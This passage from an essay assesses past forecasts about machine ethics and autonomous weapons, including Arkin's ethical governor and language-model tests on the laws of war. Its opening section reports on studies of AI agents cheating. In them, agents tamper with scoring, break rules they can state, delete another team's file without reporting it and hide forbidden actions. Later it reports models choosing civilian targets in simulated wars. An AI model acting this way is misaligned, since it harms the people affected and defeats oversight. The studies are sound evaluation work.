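Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to finish ordinary work tasks. The test has 25 scenarios, and cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space on a shared system. It deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

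Cheating rates varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, according to 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report. Small differences mean little, because the margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, but the difference between 1 percent and 60 percent is far too large to be due to chance.

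Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, suggest that at least some models break rules they understand, so a high cheating rate need not mean that a model has misunderstood what its user wants. The institute gave models cybersecurity exercises with explicit rules and used a second model to look for actions that broke them. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out anyway. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

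Reminding models of the rules reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 attempts. The models cheated in 33.0 percent of attempts when the instructions didn't mention cheating. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the rate to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and a warning led four models to cheat more. Hacking exercises reward people for getting around obstacles, so they may bring out more cheating than office work would.

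Agents have also misbehaved outside tests. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, kept by the AI evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 involve both deception and going beyond the task. The list can't be used to work out how often agents do this, because nobody knows how many tasks they completed without trouble.

Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* than Kutasov and colleagues had been seven months earlier. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentioned that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues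 had found one kind of training that generalized well and another that generalized badly, while Lindsey was describing how such training usually turns out.

### Have ethical machines arrived?

Language models do in writing most of what Moor expected of an explicit ethical agent, across a huge range of subjects. The objection he took most seriously, that computers lack common sense, is now much weaker. Conduct has also been improving, at least in the best models. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), a post by the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned", though Hubinger remains very worried about future ones. Models sometimes cheat even though they can state that cheating is wrong, but people do too, and nobody concludes from this that people are incapable of ethical reasoning.

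The case against counting language models as a success for machine ethics is that the field set out to make machines that act ethically. Anyone who read the principle behind the Andersons' Nao robot could predict its behaviour, though it could deal only with medicine reminders. A language model can discuss almost any dilemma, but its written reasons may have little to do with what it does next and may leave out much of what led to the action. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This weakens the Andersons' argument that an ethical machine could justify its own decisions.

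The stricter standard is closer to what the founders wanted. Hardly anyone in 2006 would have been satisfied with a care robot that explained well why it should call the doctor but falsified the patient's record one time in twenty-five. Even so, general moral judgement had seemed the hardest part to achieve, and most of the researchers who achieved it weren't working on machine ethics.

### Score cards

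Moor and Allen gave no dates, so their ratios depend on what their words meant. The ratios below take Moor's "near future" as ten years and Allen's "remote" as at least twenty. They use 2024, when Aharoni and colleagues published their test, as the year in which machines gave competent answers to a wide range of moral questions. For Allen's forecast this gives

r = (2024 − 2011) / 20 = 0.65

| Speaker and date | Kind | Deadline | Threshold | Outcome by December 2026 | Grade | Timing ratio |
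|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moor, 2007: widely competent ethical robots unlikely, judged by answers | Forecast | "Near future" | Demonstrated | Language models by 2024 | Cannot be scored; right if the near future is ten years | 1.7 |
| Same, judged by conduct | Forecast | "Near future" | Demonstrated | Some agents rarely cheat, but none has proved reliable across a wide range of situations | Cannot be scored; right if the near future is ten years | At least 1.9 |
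| Allen, 2011: machines that follow moral principles remote, judged by answers | Forecast | None | Demonstrated | Language models by 2024 | Cannot be scored; date too late if "remote" means twenty years | 0.65 |
| Same, judged by conduct | Forecast | None | Demonstrated | Models still break rules they can state | Cannot be scored; open if "remote" means twenty years | At least 0.75 |
| Anderson and colleagues, 2006: ethical advisers first, machines that act for themselves later | Research plan | None | None given | Chatbots gave moral advice before agents were common | Cannot be scored; right about the order | None |
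| Wallach, 2007: hybrids of principles and learning necessary | Prediction of need | "Eventually" | None given | Anthropic combines written principles with examples and feedback | Cannot be scored; supported so far | None |

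## Arkin's claim that robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers

The founders of machine ethics wrote mostly about patients and care robots, but Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, applied machine ethics to weapons. From 2006 to 2009 the US Army funded his work on software meant to make armed robots obey the laws of war, and he came to believe that such robots could eventually do so better than soldiers.

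### The thesis and its limits

In November 2008 Arkin told the New York Times that "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can". He called this a research hypothesis. The publisher of his 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, still quotes the statement.

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin wrote that he did not expect any robot to be perfectly ethical in battle. But he thought that fewer civilians would die if robots broke the laws of war less often than soldiers, and that this was reason enough to build them. He also wanted the robots to do the military job as well as soldiers, which rules out a robot that avoids war crimes only by never firing.

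The claim is also narrow. Arkin expected robots to accompany soldiers on specialised missions, such as finding snipers or clearing buildings, not to replace them one for one. In notes on the website of the public radio programme The World (2013), he wrote that the robots were for "total war scenarios" and not for places full of civilians. He called this bounded morality, meaning that a robot needs only enough judgement for one kind of situation. The limit makes his claim easier to fulfil but less useful, since the United States was then fighting mostly among civilians. His example of clearing buildings fits the limit poorly, because civilians often shelter in them.

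Arkin gave six reasons for optimism:

- A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain.
- Robots will have better sensors than people, such as radar that sees through walls.
- Engineers can build robots without fear or anger.
- Robots need not ignore evidence that contradicts what they expect. Arkin thought this human failing had contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.
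- Robots can combine information from many sources faster than a person can.
- A robot that works alongside soldiers can report their violations, which may deter them.

Arkin's best argument is probably that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. A soldier who waits to be sure an approaching car is a threat may die, while losing a robot that waits may only cost money. But a remotely controlled robot has the same advantage, so the argument supports taking people out of danger more than letting robots choose targets.

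Arkin was cautious about dates:

- In his 2007 technical report, which Schneier (2008) quoted in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, he called his first steps "very preliminary" and thought it was too early to tell whether the project would succeed.
- In his notes for The World, he did not expect anyone to use the results in the near future. They were for "the so-called war after next". (The notes carry a 2013 date, but he probably wrote them in early 2009, since they describe his book as upcoming.)
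- In spring 2009, in *Ethical Robots in Warfare*, he wrote that robots could "ultimately" be more humane than people, and stressed that "ultimately" was the key word.
- In July 2009 he admitted that the technology to tell combatants from noncombatants did not exist, but saw no fundamental obstacle to it, according to Georgia Tech's *Military Robots for the 'War After Next'*.
- In September 2010 he thought a working version of his software was at least a decade away, according to Anderson (2010), in *How Does a Terminator Know When to Not Terminate?*, an article for Discover magazine.
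- In 2013, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he thought robots could outperform soldiers, "but not soon and not easily".

Only the 2010 statement includes a number of years, and the wording is the magazine's.

### The survey of troops in Iraq

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers came from a November 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office, based on a survey of American soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq. Arkin quotes these results:

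| Result | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Had hit or kicked a noncombatant, or damaged Iraqi property, when it wasn't necessary | About 10% | About 10% |
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
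| Had faced ethical situations in which they didn't know what to do | 28% | 31% |

More than a third of the troops thought torture should be allowed to save a comrade or to obtain important information. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels, which supports Arkin's point about emotion.

The survey is good evidence that many soldiers held attitudes that put civilians at risk. It is a much weaker baseline for robots because it doesn't measure how often soldiers attacked the wrong people. A robot is unlikely to kick a prisoner out of anger, but it might mistake a shepherd for a fighter, and the survey gives no human rate for that kind of error. The troops were also fighting insurgents among civilians, and Arkin did not intend his robots for that kind of war.

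### How the ethical governor works

Arkin's main invention was the ethical governor, a program that checks every attack a robot proposes before the weapon can fire. He named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits. In his final report to the army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), Arkin called the software an artificial "conscience".

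The governor has two sets of rules. Prohibitions forbid an attack. Most come from the laws of war, such as the ban on attacking hospitals. Obligations require an attack and come from the orders for a particular mission, such as "engage enemy convoys". The governor allows the robot to fire only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The robot's certainty that it has identified the target, λ, reaches a threshold τ that people set before the mission (λ ≥ τ).
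2. No prohibition applies.
3. At least one obligation applies.
4. The expected harm to civilians is no greater than the target's importance allows.

If any condition fails, the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason. The third condition makes the governor stricter than the laws of war, because a robot with no orders to attack a target must leave it alone even if the attack would be lawful.

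For the fourth condition, a person rates the target's military importance from 1 to 5. A target rated 1 justifies no civilian harm, and one rated 5 can justify a high level of it. The software starts with the most effective weapon and searches for the position from which firing would cause the least harm. If firing from there would still cause too much harm, it tries the next weapon.

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, enemy soldiers have gathered for a funeral in a cemetery, inside an area where people have authorised attacks. The drone's control software proposes an attack, because the team had set it to attack every enemy it identified. The governor then lists the relevant facts: the drone has identified the target, the target is in the authorised area, it is a gathering of soldiers, and it is near a cultural landmark. One prohibition reads, in logical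 form,

target identified AND target near a cultural landmark

Both parts are true, so the prohibition applies and the governor blocks the attack without evaluating the obligations or the choice of weapon. The drone continues its mission.

The scenario resembles a real case from July 2006, when an American drone photographed about 190 suspected Taliban fighters at a funeral in Afghanistan and commanders decided not to attack because their rules protected cemeteries. The governor produced the same decision as the commanders, so the test shows that software can follow this rule, but not that it does so better than soldiers.

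In a harder scenario, an enemy convoy is near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The convoy is rated 2 for importance, which allows a low level of civilian harm. The drone carries four Hellfire missiles, each with a 20 percent chance of stopping the convoy, and two guided bombs, each with a 90 percent chance. The team made up these figures for the test. The governor finds a position from which a bomb would miss both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it permits the attack.

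This result exposes a flaw in the search. A missile endangers civilians within 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb. If the shots were independent, four missiles would stop the convoy with a probability of

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59

A careful commander might prefer that to risking the taxi, but the software never evaluates it because it stops at the first weapon whose harm is acceptable. The laws of war require attackers to take feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm, including in their choice of weapon.

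Two other programs support the governor. Before a mission, the responsibility adviser shows the operator what the robot may do and requires a person to accept responsibility for it. After an attack, the ethical adaptor compares the actual harm with the estimate. If the harm was worse than expected, the adaptor increases a number that represents guilt and disables weapons as that number rises, starting with the most destructive. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) thought that robots in other jobs, including childcare and care for the elderly, would need moral standards too.

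### What the governor takes as given

The governor reasons about facts that come from elsewhere, much as the Andersons' medical program relied on people to supply its scores.

| Input | Where it comes from | Result of an error |
|---|---|---|
| The target is a combatant | Recognition software that did not yet exist | The robot attacks a civilian |
| The target is wounded or has surrendered | The same software | The robot kills someone the law protects |
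| A cultural or medical site is nearby | Maps, sensors and intelligence | The prohibition doesn't apply |
| The target's importance | A person | The governor permits too much civilian harm |
| Civilians nearby and the reach of each weapon | Sensors and tables | The governor underestimates the harm |

If the cemetery were missing from the drone's map, nothing else on the governor's list of facts would protect the mourners. Arkin had worked on the part of the problem that logic could solve, but most of his critics were worried about identification. He acknowledged that assuming it would be accurate was a major assumption. Anderson reports that Arkin considered the governor too rudimentary even for a field prototype.

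### Could a machine tell a civilian from a fighter?

In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch concluded in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons could not comply with the laws of war. It imagined a frightened mother who runs towards a soldier because her children are playing with toy guns near him. The soldier might understand her fear, while a robot might register only a running adult and two armed people. The organisation also argued that such weapons would "inherently lack human qualities" that restrain killing (Human Rights Watch, 2012). Some of Arkin's own evidence supports this argument, including a study of 400 American soldiers in the Second World War in which only 15 percent had fired at enemy positions. Historians have questioned the study, but if it is right, many soldiers are reluctant to kill, and Arkin's robots would lack that restraint.

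Noel Sharkey, who predicted in 2008 that robots would be unable to tell friend from foe for at least 50 years, had a more technical objection. The law defines a civilian mainly as somebody who is not a combatant, so there is nothing specific to program a robot to detect. According to Colin Allen, the sentry guns on the Korean border couldn't even tell a child from an adult (Anderson).

A case from August 2007 offers evidence for both sides. An American drone crew saw four men on an Afghan hilltop at two in the morning, took them for insurgents and began preparing to fire a missile. Their commander, Colonel David Sullivan, noticed that two of the men were doing sit-ups and push-ups, which he had never seen the Taliban do in such groups. He had the identification checked again, and the men turned out to be American soldiers. The crew nearly made a fatal mistake, which supports Arkin's argument,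 but Sullivan prevented it by noticing an odd detail that no one would have thought to write into a rule.

Arkin and his critics agreed that no machine of 2009 could reliably tell fighters from civilians, but they disagreed about how long this would remain true. Sharkey expected it to last for decades. Human Rights Watch went further by using the word "inherently", which suggests that better engineering would not help. This last claim is the hardest to support, because a list of what machines lack may describe only the machines of the day.

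Arkin replied that saying a thing can't be built doesn't make it so, and gave supersonic aircraft and self-driving cars as examples. This counters the claim that such robots could never be built, but gives no reason to expect success. He also argued that a robot on a narrow mission doesn't need all of a person's moral abilities to break the law less often than soldiers do. This is his strongest reply because it depends on error rates, which could be measured.

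Arkin also replied that Human Rights Watch had itself treated precision-guided weapons as a moral necessity in cities, so it should welcome robots if they turned out to protect civilians better. The comparison only partly works, because precision guidance helps a bomb hit a target that a person has chosen, and Arkin's robot would also have to choose its targets well.

Arkin and his critics were closer on policy than their reputations suggest. Arkin supported a moratorium on deploying such weapons until they met international standards, and was "not averse" to a ban. In his own opinion survey, 66 percent of respondents wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, and 56 percent found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life in war (Arkin). A robot that behaved only slightly better than a soldier might therefore satisfy Arkin but few other people. The respondents,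 typically young Western men who liked technology, did not represent the public, but a less enthusiastic group would probably have wanted even higher standards.

### The governor and ASIMOV

No armed force is publicly known to have fielded an ethical governor by December 2026, though an army might not announce one. The idea is still mostly a proposal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) recommends turning rules of engagement into code that runs before a military system acts, but leaves lethal weapons for later. Arkin was right that armies would build weapons that choose their own targets, as Russia's V2U drone does, but they built them without his software.

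Researchers have rebuilt parts of Arkin's governor around language models. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) describes a language model that guards a checkpoint under written rules and a second model that checks its decisions. One rule forbids violent force "unless hostile intent is confirmed by sensor evidence", and another requires the model to keep watching if a person's intent is unclear. The rules don't explain how a sensor can confirm what somebody intends.

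DARPA's ASIMOV programme, which began in 2024, is developing benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to do it. A system might be ready to hunt submarines in an empty sea, for example, but not to guard a market. DARPA's call for proposals asked for benchmarks and a prototype evaluation system, but not a governor. By December 2024 it had awarded seven contracts (DARPA, 2024), including one worth $8 million to CoVar, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024). In May 2025 Duality AI (2025) announced that it would provide simulations for two of the teams. DARPA doesn't seem to have published any test results since then, so the programme doesn't yet provide evidence for either side.

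### Tests of AI on the laws of war

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which language models played the leaders of warring nations. Each turn, a model chose three actions from a list of 30 that included strikes on hospitals and refugee camps. Gemini 2.5 chose at least one civilian target in 16.7 percent of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama 3.1 in 66.7 percent. The models also accepted more expected civilian deaths as the crises went on.

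Drinkall acknowledges that the models may have been encouraged to attack because half of the available actions were strikes. But the list clearly labelled the civilian targets, so the models did not mistake them for military ones. A governor with one rule against attacking civilian sites would have blocked all of these strikes. This is the best evidence so far that Arkin's software could be useful, although he designed it for robots with far simpler controllers than a language model.

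*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Experts in military law wrote checklists for each kind of legal problem, and three language models marked the answers against these checklists. The compliance score is the share of legal tests in which a model's recommendation was lawful.

| Models | Compliance score |
|---|---|
| Three leading commercial models | 85.0–92.0% |
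| Three large open models | 75.6–82.2% |
| Three small models that can run on a laptop | 31.0–38.5% |
| The same small models, compressed to save memory | 7.5–14.5% |

The small models matter most for autonomous weapons, because a drone that loses its radio link can use only its onboard computer. These models sometimes approved attacks on hospitals without noting that hospitals are protected. They were also slow, usually taking 17 to 31 seconds per decision, although the researchers had set a limit of five. The best commercial models made subtler mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality.

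Li and colleagues found that models that identified more of the legal limits also broke fewer of them, and concluded that most violations came from missing a limit rather than ignoring it. Drinkall's results with clearly labelled hospitals suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The scoring also has a weakness, because all three judging models were among the nine being tested. Developers have released stronger models since the tests in early 2026.

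The best model's 8 percent of unlawful answers can't be meaningfully compared with the 10 percent of American troops who admitted mistreating civilians, so the two figures don't show that Arkin was right. The first is a share of written dilemmas chosen for their difficulty, while the second is a share of people, each of whom had made thousands of decisions in Iraq.

Both experiments also described the situation in words, so they tested legal judgement but not whether a machine can recognise a civilian by sight. Evidence on vision is thinner. In *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), the best general models scored between 58 and 65 percent on one set of images, depending on how the researchers worded the question. Those models date from 2024, and recognising types of object is easier than recognising a civilian. Alblas, Liezenga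 and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, identify the scarcity of military images in training data as a lasting difficulty. A system may therefore do well on ordinary photographs but make systematic errors on a battlefield.

### The missing comparison with soldiers

Settling Arkin's claim would require comparing robots and soldiers in similar encounters. The record of each encounter would need to show who was actually there, whether the robot or soldier attacked, and whether holding fire let a fighter escape. The comparison would have to include encounters without an attack, because otherwise no one could calculate an error rate, and a robot that refused to shoot anyone would appear to make no mistakes.

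The comparison would also have to be large. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack in 1 percent of encounters and robots in 0.5 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group would need about

7.84 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) / (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 4,700

encounters. Armies rarely investigate that many attacks, and they hardly ever record the attacks they decided against. In Ukraine drones also work mostly near the front, where few civilians remain, so a low rate of civilian deaths there would reveal little about how the same drones would behave in a city.

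A laboratory test would be much easier and would need no new weapons. Researchers could choose recordings of real encounters whose outcomes they know, then show them to soldiers and machines with the same time limit. The test would leave out fear and exhaustion, the conditions under which Arkin expected robots to do best, but it would measure the ability his critics doubted most. No such comparison seems to have been published.

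### Score cards

Arkin's phrase "the war after next" is too vague to grade. Counting from Iraq and Afghanistan, it could mean the campaign against Islamic State that began in 2014, but he probably meant a later generation of warfare. His "at least a decade" meant not before 2020, which has proved correct. That was easy to get right, since it would also be correct if nobody ever built a working governor.

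Human Rights Watch was right about the machines that existed in 2012, but its broader claim has no date and nobody has tested it properly. In the same Discover article, Anderson made the bolder prediction that an army might field a robot able to kill without an operator "before the decade is out". The drone used in Libya in 2020 fulfils that prediction if the decade includes 2020.

| Speaker and date | Kind | Deadline | Threshold | Outcome by December 2026 | Grade | Timing ratio |
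|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkin, 2008: robots can behave more ethically than soldiers | Forecast | None ("ultimately") | Demonstrated | No comparison with soldiers | Cannot be scored | None |
| Arkin, about 2009: ethical robots for "the war after next" | Research aim | Unclear | Fielded | No known governor in service | Cannot be scored | None |
| Arkin, in Anderson, 2010: a working governor at least a decade away | Forecast | Not before 2020 | Fielded | No known governor in service | Met | At least 1.6 |
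| Anderson, 2010: a robot that can kill without an operator | Forecast | By 2020 | Fielded | Drone with an autonomous mode in Libya in 2020 | Met; date too early if the decade ended in 2019 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Human Rights Watch, 2012: autonomous weapons could not obey the laws of war | Forecast | None | Demonstrated | Language models give mostly lawful answers on paper; no adequate field test | Cannot be scored; right about the machines of 2012 | None |

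## The scores compared, and the errors that recur

The score cards contain 51 predictions from 2000 to 2019. Of these, 25 have a settled grade, five are still open, and 21 can't be scored, mostly because the speaker gave no usable date. A prediction with several readings counts once, under its main grade. The count excludes three statements about a treaty because they date from after 2019.

| Prediction | Kind | Threshold | Grade | Timing ratio |
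|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2015: autonomous weapons feasible in years, not decades | Forecast | Deployment feasible | Met | 0.25–1.0 |
| Human Rights Watch, 2012: autonomous weapons within 20 to 30 years | Warning | Fielded | Met | 0.27–0.4 |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, 2005: processor with the brain's speed | Forecast | On sale | Met | At most 0.8 |
| Shoemaker, 2005: robot convoys | Forecast | Demonstrated | Met | 0.9 |
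| Anderson, 2010: robot that can kill without an operator | Forecast | Fielded | Met | 1.0–1.1 |
| National Research Council, 2002: Hunter-Killer not before 2025 | Forecast | Ready to field | Met | At least 1.0 |
| Arkin, 2010: ethical governor not before 2020 | Forecast | Fielded | Met | At least 1.6 |
| Veruggio, 2006: no conscious robots before 2016 | Forecast | Demonstrated | Met | At least 2.0 |
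| British Ministry of Defence, 2011: autonomous swarms | Forecast | Fielded | Date too early | At least 1.1 |
| Zeng, 2018: lethal autonomous weapons commonplace | Forecast | Routine use | Date too early | At least 1.1 |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, 2005: carrier combat drone | Target | Fielded | Date too early | At least 1.4 |
| Warner, 2000: a third of military vehicles robotic | Target | Fielded | Date too early | At least 1.7 |
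| Wallach and Allen, 2009: catastrophe from a computer's decision | Warning | First incident | Date too early | 1.8–3.0 |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, 2002: carrier combat drone | Target | Fielded | Date too early | At least 2.0 |
| Pentagon, 2005: robots a major fighting force | Forecast | Routine use | Date too early | At least 2.1 |
| Johnson, 2005: many infantry missions | Forecast | Fielded | Date too early | At least 2.1 |
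| Office of the Secretary of Defense, 2002: F-16-size combat drones | Forecast | Fielded | Date too early | At least 2.4 |
| U.S. Congress, 2000: a third of deep-strike aircraft unmanned | Target | Fielded | Date too early | At least 2.6 |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, 2002: combat drone assessed | Target | Operational assessment | Date too early | At least 3.0 |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, 2005: combat drones against air defences | Forecast | Fielded | Date too early | At least 4.2 |
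| South Korea, 2006: a robot in every home | Target | Routine use | Date too early | At least 5.0 |
| Russian ambassador, 2017: no autonomous weapons for 25 or 30 years | Forecast | Fielded | Date too late | About 0.3 |
| U.S. Congress, 2000: a third of new combat vehicles unmanned | Target | Fielded | Wrong in kind | None |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, 2002: terahertz processors | Forecast | On sale | Wrong in kind | None |
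| Metaculus, 2018: about six of ten AI companies pledge | Forecast | Public pledge | Wrong in kind | None |

Three of the eight successes, by the National Research Council, Arkin and Veruggio, were claims that something would not happen before a certain year. Such claims are easy to get right because they hold even if the thing never happens. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has graded his own predictions every year since 2018. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he calls his dates for people on Mars "wildly optimistic" but expects to mark them as not wrong because he had written "no earlier than". Without claims of this type, five of the 21 remaining settled predictions came true, or 24 percent.

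The median timing ratio of the 13 early dates is at least 2.1, so the typical wait has already lasted more than twice as long as the speaker expected. In 12 of the 13 cases the event still hasn't happened.

The predicted event has happened in only seven of the 25 cases, and in six of those the ratio is about 1 or less. Averaging only these seven ratios would make the forecasters look too cautious, but that would be misleading because the average leaves out slow events until they happen.

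### Speakers, kinds and thresholds

| Group | Predictions | Met | Date too early | Date too late | Wrong in kind | Open | Cannot be scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **By speaker** | | | | | | | |
| Governments and armed forces | 21 | 2 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Campaigners, and researchers who wanted limits on weapons | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Other researchers and scholars | 14 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
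| Companies, journalists and a forecasting site | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **By kind** | | | | | | | |
| Forecasts | 30 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Targets | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Warnings | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Demands, research aims and other statements | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| **All** | 51 | 8 | 13 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 21 |

Governments and armed forces seem to have done worst. Only two of their 15 settled predictions that something would happen came true, against three of six for everyone else. But officials mostly predicted uncrewed combat vehicles and jets, while the three correct predictions from others concerned autonomous weapons of any size, so small drones could fulfil them. The difference may therefore be due to what was predicted rather than who predicted it. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that accuracy was at best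 weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular field.

None of the settled targets came true. Targets are weak evidence about foresight, but the record is poor even without them, because only four of the 12 settled forecasts that something would happen came true. Only two warnings have been settled, which is too few for a comparison.

The threshold makes a clearer difference. Among the 21 predictions that something would happen, three of the five that required only a demonstration, an assessment, a feasible system or a product on sale came true, compared with two of the 11 that required a fielded system and none of the three that required routine use. The numbers are small, but the order is expected, since a system has to work before an army can buy it, and an army has to buy it before using it every day.

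### Large machines and narrow functions

All eight settled predictions about uncrewed combat vehicles and combat jets gave dates that were too early. They are weaker evidence than eight independent predictions would be, because all six aircraft predictions depended on the same American combat jet, which did not arrive, and both vehicle predictions were about the same army.

The early dates were avoidable, since the National Research Council committee studied the same army programme and expected the programme's most advanced robot no earlier than 2025. The committee based its estimate on particular machines rather than starting, as Congress had, with a target fraction and a deadline.

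Size doesn't fully explain the delays. The Reaper is also a large aircraft, but the air force bought far more than it planned. The Reaper was a bigger version of a drone already used in combat, while the uncrewed combat jets would have had to take over missions from crewed aircraft that the services still wanted.

The suspected bias toward predicting narrow functions too late rests on two statements about one technology, plus a third if the brain-speed processor counts as a narrow function. Human Rights Watch and the Russian ambassador both put autonomous weapons decades away, and small drones that choose their own targets appeared within eight years of each statement. But Anderson and the signatories of the open letter got the timing of much the same event right, and Zeng's date was too early because he expected such weapons to be commonplace by then. Shoemaker's convoy, also a narrow function,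 arrived almost on time.

### The right ability in an unexpected form

In several fields people predicted an ability correctly but not the form it would take. Ground robots in Ukraine do many of the jobs that Johnson expected, but soldiers steer them. Cheap attack drones became ubiquitous with human pilots, though Russell had thought human piloting impossible at scale. Computing power kept growing because chips did more things at once, and clock speeds did not reach the predicted terahertz. Moral judgement came from programs that learn to predict text, while most of the founders of machine ethics had written rules or trained programs on small sets of cases.

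The evidence for this error is the broadest, because its four examples come from different technologies. It is also the easiest error to find in hindsight, since a defender of a failed prediction can usually point to something that resembles what was predicted. Brooks's prediction about driverless taxis raises the same problem. The taxis arrived sooner than he predicted, but remote staff still give the cars instructions when they get stuck. He wants credit for his pessimism because the companies had promised cars that would drive themselves. His argument is reasonable, but he is judging his own prediction.

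Fairness requires judging sceptics and enthusiasts alike by the wording of their forecasts in such cases. Johnson specified "supervised autonomy", so remotely steered robots don't fulfil his forecast. Someone who had predicted only that machines would carry ammunition to the front would deserve full credit.

Some things arrived in the form engineers had described, including two demonstrations, the driverless convoy and the X-47B's carrier landing. This fits Wise's finding that predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. How people will use a machine depends on much more than whether it works.

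### Misquoted targets and claims of impossibility

People have often repeated targets as if they were forecasts. Later accounts described section 220, a goal for one army programme, as an order or a plan for all army vehicles, and some gave the date of Russia's 30 percent target as 2030 instead of 2025. These are the only two cases here, but Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found similar distortions when he traced famous AI forecasts to their sources (2016).

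People who repeat a prediction can misrepresent it, which makes past forecasters look more foolish than they were. In 1960, for example, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". People usually quote this as a forecast of human-level AI, but in the same passage Simon expected people to keep their greatest economic advantage in jobs such as face-to-face service and work on rough ground. In 1970, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another AI pioneer, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and his denial is plausible because the article contains many other errors.

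Confident denials have a mixed record. The Russian ambassador was wrong that autonomous weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years, and Russell was wrong that human pilots could not be used for tens of thousands of drones. But the National Research Council committee's doubts about total autonomy have held up so far, as has Moor's view that full ethical agents were unlikely in the foreseeable future. Sharkey's 50-year prediction has more than 30 years left. When judging a denial, it may be more useful to check whether the parts already exist than whether it uses the word "impossible". In both clear failures the parts were already available, and the uncertainty was whether anyone would combine them or train enough people.

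Wise found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions of change and predictions of no change. Distrusting sceptics as a general rule would therefore be no better than distrusting enthusiasts.

### Institutions, wars and interests

Institutions often moved more slowly than engineers. The X-47B drone landed on a carrier in 2013, but the navy then chose to develop a tanker drone instead of a combat drone. The Defense Science Board found in 2012 that the armed forces weren't fully using the autonomy they already had. Diplomats talked about autonomous weapons for 12 years without agreeing to negotiate a treaty.

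Engineering problems also caused some of the delays, and no change in procurement rules would have solved them. The American army's experimental vehicles kept needing human help, and Russian operators in Syria kept losing contact with the Uran-9.

War sped up the adoption of several machines. The fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq created demand for Reapers and for thousands of small ground robots, and the war in Ukraine made terminal guidance routine. But the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq also helped to end Future Combat Systems, because Gates thought the design of its manned vehicles didn't reflect the lessons of those wars. In wartime, militaries seem to prefer machines that soldiers can use at once to those that might do more in ten years. Brooks similarly thinks that outside events usually delay the deployment of technology in general, but that severe ones can speed it up.

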